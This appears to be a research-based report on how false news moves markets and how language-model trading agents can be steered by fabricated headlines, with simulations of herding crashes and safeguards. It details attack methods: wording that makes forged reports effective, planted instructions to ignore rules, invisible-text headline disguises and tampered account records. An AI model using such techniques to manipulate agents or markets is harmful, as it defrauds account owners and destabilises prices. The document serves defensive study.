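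In the Vinci case, the false story passed through journalists who should have checked it before publishing. On 22 November 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received a forged press release about Vinci, a large French construction company, at 16:05. According to the release, serious accounting irregularities had turned Vinci's reported profits into losses, and the company had dismissed its finance director. Two journalists on the Speed Desk, which publishes short alerts from press releases, sent out the main points between 16:06:04 and 16:07. According to the AMF, France's financial markets regulator, they did not verify anything first, even though the release contained several errors and such serious news had arrived during trading hours.

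The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019 for spreading information it should have known was false. European law makes allowances for journalism, but the regulator decided that Bloomberg had lost this protection by not following the profession's rules on checking facts. In September 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the finding and reduced the fine to €3 million. Bloomberg then appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases.

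The journalists in the Vinci case were nominally a checkpoint, because they could have refused to publish the release. But they worked so fast that they had almost no time to call the company, and the result for traders was much the same as if a program had forwarded the release.

The two most recent cases began on social media. On 22 May 2023, accounts with paid verification marks, including one that looked like Bloomberg's, helped spread a picture on Twitter that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The market dipped 0.3%, then recovered soon after the local fire department denied the report. Only the timing connects the dip to the picture, and a dip that small could have had another cause.

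The tariff headline had a much larger effect. On 7 April 2025, with share prices falling because of new US tariffs, posts on X falsely claimed that the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett had said Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, Reuters reported it and cited CNBC, and share prices jumped until the White House called it fake news. CNBC later said it had aired unconfirmed information while trying to keep up with the market's movements, so the price rise caused by the claim may also have helped to spread it.

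The same sequence shows how corroboration can fail. A program that waited for a second source would have found two respected news organisations reporting the pause, but both reports originated from the same posts. Counting outlets is safe only if they obtained the information independently.

### Why tiny average effects are compatible with crashes

An average distortion of half a basis point can easily hide a rare crash, even a fall of 76%. The test of false alarms used 20,588 observations. A fall of 76%, or 7,600 basis points, after one of them would have changed the plain average by only about 0.4 basis points.

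Even that trace would have disappeared in this study, because Von Beschwitz and colleagues capped every price change at 2% in either direction to keep a few extreme values from dominating the results. This is normal practice, and it affected less than 1% of observations at each end. But it means that a fall of 76% counts as a fall of 2% and changes the average by about 0.01 basis points. The main tests also stop after two minutes, whereas United's steep fall took about three. The study can therefore show that ordinary scoring errors do little harm on average, but not how often an error causes a crash.

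A misread story is also easier to correct than a false one. Anyone who opened the NetSuite press release could see that it was mainly about another company, so half a minute was enough to correct the error. Traders can't tell that a well-made forgery is false by reading it, so they have to wait for a denial or find evidence elsewhere. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16, 16 minutes after the low. In 2013 some firms that scanned tweets flagged the AP hoax as suspicious, but Carrier Management reported that the selling had already happened.

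While traders wait, the falling price can set off stop-loss orders. The content of the story also matters. A partnership award gives nobody a reason to sell everything, but a bankruptcy can make shares almost worthless, so someone who believes the report can rationally sell at nearly any price. Large crashes probably need several of these conditions at once: a grave and believable claim, a trusted channel, a slow denial and few willing buyers. Most scoring errors meet none of them. An attacker can choose the claim, the channel and the moment, so a deliberate forgery can probably move prices more than the average accidental error does.

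## How easily can false news steer a trading agent built on a language model?

Outsiders rarely know what a trading program had read before it sold in a real crash, but researchers can run a trading agent's decision twice, with and without a false news item, and compare the orders. Wang and Saxena did this in simulated trading, over roughly 10,000 decisions. False information changed the agent's order in 62% of the runs that tested it, while instructions planted in the same place changed it in 14%. The agent ran on an inexpensive older model and had no way to check a story. But larger models gave only partial protection, and only one of the ways the researchers tried to organise several agents worked well.

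### From a headline to an order

Wang and Saxena's agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model. For each stock, the program fills in a template with the latest price, standard indicators calculated from past prices, the account's cash and holdings, and recent news. The template includes an instruction to follow the trend by leaning towards buying when the price is above its recent averages and selling when it is below them. The model must answer with "buy", "sell" or "hold", a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Another program can then act on the answer without anyone reading it.

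In other systems, the language model only interprets the news and a formula makes the decision. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system of this kind. A language model matches each headline to a company and scores its tone from −1 to 1, while a separate model forecasts the next day's price. The system then combines the two:

score = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × average tone over seven days

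The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The system buys if the score is above a set threshold, sells short if the score is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise keeps its cash. Because of the seven-day average, one distorted headline can affect decisions for a week.

Retail brokers began offering trading agents to customers in 2026. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million users, began letting customers connect their own agents in May, and Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. At around 200 uses per account a day, most were probably requests for data rather than orders.

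Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app that day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described this as a launch, although Robinhood's announcement said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. *睡着觉也能炒股* (卜), a Chinese news report on the announcement, lists the available models as GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It adds that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions to those from the internet or a friend, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for losses.

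An agent can spend only the money in its own account. By default the customer has to approve each trade, but customers can switch approval off at any time. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. This gives customers a reason to switch approval off, because they can't approve trades while they sleep. Customers can also subscribe to a service that tracks what people on social media are discussing about thousands of stocks, which could make it easier for strangers' posts to influence the agent's decisions.

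### Wang and Saxena's main test

The attacker in this experiment can only post in public and doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its instructions are. The researchers assumed that the post reaches the agent's news feed, so they did not measure how often a real post would.

They first recorded the agent's decision based on ordinary news for each of 15 US stocks, including Apple, Exxon Mobil and the much smaller Nebius. They then added one message to the news and ran the agent ten times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares, whatever the direction of the change. To check that the model's natural variation wasn't causing these changes, they also ran the agent 150 times with no added message, and its decision never changed.

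| What the attacker added | Example | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| An invented event | Police arrested the chief executive overnight | 79% |
| Invented price indicators | A panel of figures that points to a rise | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | A commentator, a newsletter and traders all report strong demand | 62% |
| One-sided evidence | Only the analysts' upgrades and other good signs | 53% |
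| A claim about mood | Traders have turned against the company | 51% |
| Instructions to the model | An order to ignore the earlier rules | 14% |

The first five rows cover 3,750 runs and the last row 3,000. Planted instructions mostly failed because they conflicted with the agent's task, whereas a false report fits it. A quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Excluding those, planted instructions succeeded 16% of the time, which narrows the gap somewhat. The researchers wrote all the messages in advance and didn't refine them against the agent, so a persistent attacker might do better with either method.

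Two invented events steered the agent every time, on all 15 stocks: the chief executive's arrest, and the finance chief's resignation after admitting that the company had inflated its revenue. Because repeated runs on one stock tend to agree, Wang and Saxena count each stock, rather than each run, as an independent observation. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the success rate.

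In tests on three stocks, the attack always worked, even when the researchers buried the false item among up to 240 other headlines. But those headlines were general market commentary, and the researchers did not test genuine news about the same company that contradicted the false report. The agent did check which company a story was about, and messages that named a different company from the one it was considering changed only 7% of decisions.

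In a further 990 runs, the researchers used 22 rumours modelled on events known to move share prices. Rumours about regulators and legal trouble changed 67% of decisions, while vague talk about a stock's prospects changed 26%. When a rumour changed a decision, the new action matched the attacker's intended direction 87% of the time. An attacker with a specific rumour could therefore usually choose whether the agent bought or sold.

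### Why the wording and the agent's plan matter

A false report's wording could matter as much as its claim. Wang and Saxena tested a false report of a chief executive's arrest, changing one feature at a time. Removing the phrases that suggested a source, such as "federal investigators", cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Removing the signs of urgency, such as "BREAKING" and "this morning", had the same effect, although the report still described the arrest. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced the success rate by 60% to 80%.

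The likely explanation is that the agent has only the text to judge by. It can't call the company to check, so it treats the way a report is written as evidence of whether it is true. Genuine urgent news usually includes a source and a time, and the model has probably learned this from its training data. An attacker can easily add a source and the word "BREAKING" to a false report.

However, the evidence for the drop to 0% is thin, because it comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. The researchers also counted the phrase "trading halt" as a source, though it is arguably a second piece of bad news. The finding may also be specific to trading. Wang and Saxena cite work by Lu and Zhang (2026) on systems that use news articles to forecast events, where the publisher's name made no difference. Such systems are still easy to mislead, since *One Fabrication Is Enough*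 (2026) reports that a single fake article changes their forecasts.

Success also depended on what the agent had planned to do, partly because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the agent's decision. False good news therefore fails when the agent already plans to buy. Invented indicators, which typically pointed to a rise, changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to do nothing but only 12% when it had planned to buy. Invented events changed 69% of decisions to do nothing and all decisions to buy.

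Some of these changes would have had no effect in an account that didn't allow short selling. The agent owned no shares in the main test, so an order to sell meant selling short, and the broker for such an account would refuse it. In another test the agent did own shares, and no attack changed its decision. It was already going to sell before the attacks, so this result doesn't show that it can resist them.

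The owner's instructions also affected how easily rumours swayed the agent. On five stocks, rumours changed 70% of decisions when the instructions told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when they told it to trade only on very clear signals. The cautious instructions protected the agent completely on the three stocks where it would otherwise have done nothing, but hardly at all on the two it planned to buy.

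### Why a text filter can't separate true reports from false ones

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter screening news before it reaches the agent can't tell a false report from a true one of the same form if it examines only the text.

Suppose the filter D gives each text x the value 1 if it blocks the text and 0 if it lets it through. A false report of an arrest can use exactly the same words as a true one, and the filter must then treat them alike. More generally, if true and false reports of this kind share the same features, then

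P(D(x) = 1 given that x is false) = P(D(x) = 1 given that x is true)

A filter that blocks 90% of invented arrests would therefore also block 90% of real ones, and the agent would miss the news that matters most to its owner. The wording test supports this, because the features that made the false report effective also appear in real urgent news.

The argument depends on how good the forgery is. A filter might have caught the style errors in the fake AP tweet of 2013, but a language model makes such errors easy to avoid. The argument also doesn't apply to defences that use something besides the text, such as a limit on how much the agent can trade on an unverified claim.

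### Larger models and teams of agents

GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, resisted some attacks much better. Wang and Saxena tried five of their most effective messages on five stocks. The messages changed 65% of decisions with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5, a more recent model that reasons at length before it answers. Invented indicators never misled GPT-4o, probably because the real ones were in the same prompt for comparison. Invented events still succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-4o had nothing to compare an invented arrest with, for example.

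GPT-5 did better on invented events, which changed 43% of its decisions, and it ignored them completely on the two stocks where it had planned to do nothing. But invented indicators changed 60% of its decisions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more capable models check a claim against their other data. The 60% figure comes from only 15 runs, so it may be partly chance.

Another test compared models from three companies. In the main experiment, the false item came at the end of the news and was labelled as adversarial. In this test, the researchers also placed it at the beginning, unlabelled, like an ordinary headline.

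| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune if the researchers had tested only the labelled version. The label and the position changed together, so the test can't show which of them mattered. The rates also don't measure how vulnerable each model is in general, because the researchers used only three stocks and the 12 rumours that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. The test does show that a false item written for one company's model often works on another's.

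Splitting the work among several agents helped only in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight stocks, using the same false news items and the same final trading instructions in each.

- A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs.
- In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to a trader. The rate was 28%.
- With an aggregator, three analysts separately assessed the company's finances, its price and the market's mood. A fourth agent combined their reports for the trader, and the rate was 9%.
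- In a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds and the trader received the whole discussion. The rate was 74%.

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, but the arrangements differed in what reached the trader. The aggregator weighed the story against the other analysts' reports and passed on a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until it looked like a shared conclusion. Because a team might also score well by trading less, the researchers compared each arrangement's decisions with the decisions it made without the false story. By this measure, the rates were 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate.

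Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They fed agents a stream of negative posts about Apple while replaying November 2021. The posts lowered a single agent's return for the month by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points. With three analysts and one coordinator, the drop was 0.6 to 4.4 points. It was at most 1.3 points when one coordinator looked only for good signs, another only for bad ones, and a third combined their views. Posts of random tone did no harm. The ranking was the same with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, but the test covered only one stock and one month. Na and colleagues (2026), whom Wang and Saxena cite, concluded that no arrangement is robust in itself.

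If a true report reads just like a false one, an aggregator that plays down invented arrests will presumably play down real ones too, which these tests did not measure. The price indicators wouldn't help in the first minutes after a real arrest, because they describe the past. Wang and Saxena put the aggregator's rate of false alarms at about zero, but they measured it on ordinary news that contained no real report of that kind.

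### Attackers with more access

Other researchers have assumed an attacker who can do more than post from a public account. Rizvani and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter headlines before they reach the trading system, such as a dishonest editor. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker learn from the agent's past decisions and change part of its prompt. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) places the attacker inside the operator's own system.

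| Study | What the attacker can do | Simulated test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Post in public | 15 US stocks, one decision at a time | 62% of decisions changed |
| Sua and colleagues | Supply 15% to 75% of the social media posts that the agents read | Apple, one month | A single agent's return fell by 5 to 6 points |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one company's headlines on one day | 10 US stocks, 14 months | Return fell by 3 to 4 points on average and 17.7 at worst |
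| Liu and colleagues | Add altered news every day, learn from the results and change part of the prompt | Bitcoin, 60 days | 27% of decisions changed |
| Yan and colleagues | Tamper with the news, tools, prompt or account records | About 100 US stocks, one month | False news cut one agent's return from 11.6% to 5.3% |

These results can't be ranked because the agents, markets and measures of success all differ. Liu and colleagues' attacker had more access than Wang and Saxena's but changed a smaller share of decisions. However, his messages were small edits to real news that also had to get past a detector, while Wang and Saxena's most effective items were dramatic, made-up stories. Liu and colleagues also tested a partial defence, which gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. It reduced the share of changed decisions from 27% (16 days)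 to 18% (11 days).

Rizvani and colleagues' attacks exploited differences between what a person sees in a headline and what software processes. One disguise kept the language model from recognising the company's name in 99% of headlines. The other added text, invisible to readers, that made good news seem bad, and it reversed the tone of about two thirds of headlines. A person checking the agent's decision against the headline on the screen would have found nothing wrong with the headline. Wang and Saxena's false items are visible, so a human reader could at least question them.

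The effect of altering a single day's headlines varied widely. The worst case, a change to Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, removed nearly all of the system's 19.2% return over the 14 months. A change to Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the return by 4.6 percentage points. One changed trade alters how much money is available for later trades, so the final result depends heavily on what the market does next.

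In a test by Yan and colleagues, a trading agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with real news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with false news. The test covered a single month and ignored trading costs, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Their most damaging attack, instead of using false news, made one agent's software report that the agent still owned shares it had already sold. The agent kept selling, built up a growing bet against a rising market and lost 61% of its money.

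A changed decision doesn't always cost the victim money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading on six stocks with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 borrowed. A single false item left the account slightly better off on average. Repeated false good news made the agent put $16,000 to $17,000 into the attacker's chosen stock each time. Because the market was rising, the account ended an average of $1,309 ahead of an undisturbed one. Repeated bad news left it $309 behind. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three less effective attacks raised the agent's return from 23.5% to at least 39.9%. The attacker controls the trade but not what the market does afterwards. To profit, he needs his own money in the market before the agent's order arrives, and the gain would be larger if many agents received the same post.

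### How the test agents differ from a real account

All these experiments used simulated trading, mostly with small or older models. Wang and Saxena justify using GPT-4o-mini by arguing that news loses its value within minutes and that ordinary customers want cheap agents. But Robinhood's customers can choose GPT-6 or Opus 4.8, which weakens that argument. None of the five studies tested those models or the strongest ones available in December 2026. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar averages, which is a reason not to assume so.

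A real agent may also be able to check the news before it trades. Wang and Saxena's agent decided in a single step and couldn't look anything up, whereas Robinhood's agents can use dozens of sources of market data. An agent that searched for confirmation of an arrest before selling might avoid the error. But the search could return copies of the same false post, and each new source gives outsiders another way to influence the agent.

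The other important difference is that none of the experiments included the customer's approval. How much that approval helps probably depends on what the customer sees. Wang and Saxena's agent gives a brief reason for each order, and after a false report of an arrest, that reason would presumably be the arrest. A customer who approved the sale based on that reason would be relying on the same false report.

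## When can one false headline make many trading agents crash a market?

One false headline can crash a stock when several hundred trading agents own it, act on that headline and sell within the same few minutes. False news often changes a single agent's order, but one agent selling a few hundred shares barely moves the price. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), 200 agents were usually enough to crash a stock in a simulated market. That stock was thinly traded and each agent owned about $30,000 of it, so crashing a large company's shares would take many more agents. No crash of this kind appears to have happened in a real market yet.

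### Why agents built on different models act alike

If traders make independent mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel out, because some people buy too early while others sell too early. Mistakes that traders share don't cancel out, however many traders there are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. Then

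variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between forecasting agents that used the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Using models from different companies gives only limited protection, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came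 from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trading decision that the gap between price and true value explained. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Even a very large group of different models would still have had about half the variance of a single model. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so this is modest evidence by itself, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' much larger study.

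Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement between models depends on an assumption about how independent models would behave. If one wrong answer is more plausible than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it, and the 33% baseline is too low. *TrustTrade* (2026) reports that different trading agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions. A dramatic headline may still make such agents respond alike, as happened with the three models that Wang and Saxena tested.

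Agents also share their sources of information. Of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read news and 12 used models from the GPT-4 family. Sharing accurate information can be useful. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices stayed closer to the stock's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this attack combined false evidence with instructions.

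Financial authorities have raised the same concern. Wang and Saxena report that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in 2024 that common models and data could make institutions behave alike. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress (Breeden, 2026). She mentioned a meltdown only when asking whether markets need a switch to stop trading if one occurred, though Wang and Saxena describe the speech as a warning that agents could cause a market meltdown. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

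The Bank of England is testing whether AI agents could amplify a sell-off by herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to simulate a market of AI portfolio managers. That work was still under way in June, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

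### How three models reacted to one headline

Wang and Saxena first measured how models trade, then used those measurements to control the agents in their simulation. They tested three inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received a description of a stock's recent prices and of an account that owned 300 shares, and had to answer with an order to buy, sell or hold.

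The researchers varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, and tested accounts that had just bought the shares and accounts that had already lost 3%. Half of the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting. Each model answered each of the 108 descriptions three times.

A false headline could make all three models sell, while a falling price alone mainly affected DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, Gemini. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the account was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

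The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold everything in response to the forged Emulex press release of 2000, but the models differed in their responses to the other three hoaxes.

| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, with the president's name removed | 99% | 96% | Almost never |
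| Pentagon explosion report, 2023 | 99% | 90% | Almost never |
| Tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna chose to hold in 318 of its 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and its stated reason was usually that the item needed confirmation. It didn't apply the same caution to the Emulex release, perhaps because a formal press release looks more like ordinary company news.

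Gemini's response to the AP tweet depended on whether it named Barack Obama. With his name, as in the original, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous hoax from its training data rather than judged whether the claim was plausible. Tests that use well-known hoaxes can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker would write a new one. The replay also can't show who sold in 2013, since these models didn't exist then.

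### Why selling at the same time moves the price more

The simulation covers one stock for one hour. The stock is worth $100 throughout, so any lower price is a mistake by the market. Three things happen each second:

1. Traders who know the stock's value buy 80 shares for every dollar that the price is below $100. They sell at the same rate when it is above $100.
2. Any agent whose turn has come makes a decision, using the probabilities measured for its model. An agent that sells places one order for its whole position of 300 shares.
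3. The program adds up all the orders and changes the price.

The rule for the price is

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + small random change

Here λ is the price impact, the amount by which one share of net buying or selling moves the price. It starts at $0.0004, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. When prices have moved sharply over the past minute, λ rises to as much as five times its starting value. This imitates the 2010 flash crash, when offers to trade became scarcer as prices became more volatile.

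Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, and the agents take turns throughout that period. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular free program, took more than 240 seconds per decision even at its fastest setting.

They tested the market with three shocks, each starting after ten minutes, and defined a flash crash as a fall to a price at least 5% below the stock's value. The first shock was the false headline, which reached an average of 14 out of 15 agents and lowered the price by only 0.1% by itself. The second was a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered the price by 2.6% when there were no agents. The third was a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowered it by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 crash.

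The speed of a sale matters because the informed traders buy only 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount. If selling continues at a steady rate, the price falls until they are buying as fast as others are selling:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

This simple calculation matches the two large sales well, but underestimates the effect of the agents.

| Seller | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Calculated fall | Simulated fall |
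|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sale, no agents | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Larger sale, no agents | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 200 DeepSeek agents | 60,000 | 4 minutes | 250 | $3.13 | At least 5% in 92% of runs |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 120,000 | 4 minutes | 500 | $6.25 | 9.6% on average |

The 200 agents own 60,000 shares, half as many as were sold in the smaller sale, but they sell them faster. If the headline reached every agent, they would sell 250 shares a second, compared with 200 in the smaller sale. It doesn't reach all of them, so the true rate is nearer 233. If they spread the 60,000 shares over an hour, they would sell about 17 a second, and the calculated price fall would be only 21 cents.

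Selling speed alone would therefore lower the price by about $3, which isn't a flash crash under the 5% definition. The rest of the fall comes from uneven orders and rising price impact. In some seconds no agent sells, while in others two or three sell 300 shares each. These bursts make the price more volatile, which increases the price impact λ, so the next burst lowers the price more. At the highest price impact, a single agent's order lowers the price by 60 cents instead of 12.

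Two of Wang and Saxena's tests support this explanation. When λ was constant, 200 agents never caused a crash. They also never caused one when each split its sale into four orders over 240 seconds, which made the bursts smaller and probably made the selling last longer.

### From 100 agents to 800

Crashes became much more likely as the number of agents rose from 100 to 200. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these.

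In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the informed traders bought. The agents' owners did not recover their losses, because the agents had sold 63% of their shares at least 5% below value. Across all runs with 400 agents, owners lost an average of 5.2% compared with keeping their shares. An attacker who had sold the stock short beforehand would have profited.

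The real hoaxes had similar effects. The Emulex release crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents, whichever model the agents used. The AP tweet and the Pentagon report crashed the market in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect on a market of Luna agents.

DeepSeek agents could also turn an ordinary sale into a crash without any false news. After the smaller sale pushed the price down, they started selling because their accounts were losing money. With 300 agents, a fall that would have been 2.6% became a flash crash in 94% of runs. After the larger sale, 400 agents increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents did not change the fall after either sale, because they never sold on price alone.

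These results for price-driven selling are less certain than those for the headline because they depend on how often a model sells in a particular situation, which Wang and Saxena estimated from nine answers. When they allowed for that uncertainty, the crash rate after the smaller sale ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents.

### Why halting works better than selling

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards with 400 agents:

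- Corroboration let an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it.
- Hard limits capped each account at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- A halt outside the model, meaning a rule-based stop that takes effect without waiting for a language model's answer, blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.

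The table gives the average of the deepest fall in each run with DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt outside the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

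Corroboration prevented every headline crash, but largely because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat the false story. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed, close to the result for 200 agents with no protection. Corroboration had no effect on the two sales, because the agents were reacting to real prices. The hard limits worked well against the sales but were slower against the headline, since agents could sell before they had lost 3%, and the market still crashed in 6% of headline runs.

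The halt helped against all three shocks because it responded to falling prices, whatever the cause. Together with the hard limits, it prevented every headline crash, even when corroboration failed for half of the agents. But it also stopped trading unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it halted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5.

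Even when bad news is true, owners can lose more from the agents' rush to sell than from being unable to sell during a halt. In another test, the stock's real value fell by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

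The loss limit worked only because it stopped the agent from trading. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and their sales triggered more. The halt didn't help because stop-loss orders bypassed it by going straight to the broker. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, had described simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible risk. A single investor can use a stop-loss safely if plenty of others are willing to buy, but hundreds of investors with the same threshold may all need buyers at once.

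That collapse is probably unrealistically large. At the model's highest price impact, selling all 120,000 shares in one second would lower the price of a $100 stock by $240, which is impossible. One forced sale can trigger the next without this flaw, so the argument for halting still holds, even though the figure of more than half may be far too high.

Few designs appear to include such protections. Wang and Saxena rated the 15 published designs on robustness and security with a framework they call FARSIGHT. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 robustness ratings and full credit in none. No paper described a trading halt enforced outside the model, and none combined corroboration with a record of each news item's source. In the seven designs with published code, they found no stop-loss or position limit enforced outside the model, and QuantAgent's code lacked the risk-monitoring agent and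 stop-loss that its paper described.

The seven programs are research designs, and none could send an order to a broker. A company that turned one into a product could add limits, and its broker might impose others. The ratings therefore show what developers would have to add if they copied these designs, but not how well commercial agents protect their customers.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

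US exchanges already have an automatic pause for individual stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The false headline did not start a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, which lowered the limit. For example, if the average has dropped to $97, the price can fall to about $92 before it reaches the limit. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2% and the agents' owners lost 4.8%. The replayed hoaxes didn't start a pause in any of 1,500 runs either.

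The larger sale was fast enough to trigger about two pauses per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, these pauses reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents. The pause is designed for sudden jumps, so a slower fall can cause serious losses without triggering it.

### How well the result applies to real markets

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time to see which ones the crash caused by the false headline depended on. The table shows the share of runs that crashed. All agents used DeepSeek, except in the runs that mixed models.

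| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as much trading by informed traders | 0% | 100% |
| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% |
| Price impact stays constant | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides at its own interval, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| Agents use three different models | 92% | 100% |
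| Agents have five different investment styles | 4% | 100% |

(The first rate is 93% rather than 92% because this comparison used 30 runs instead of 50.)

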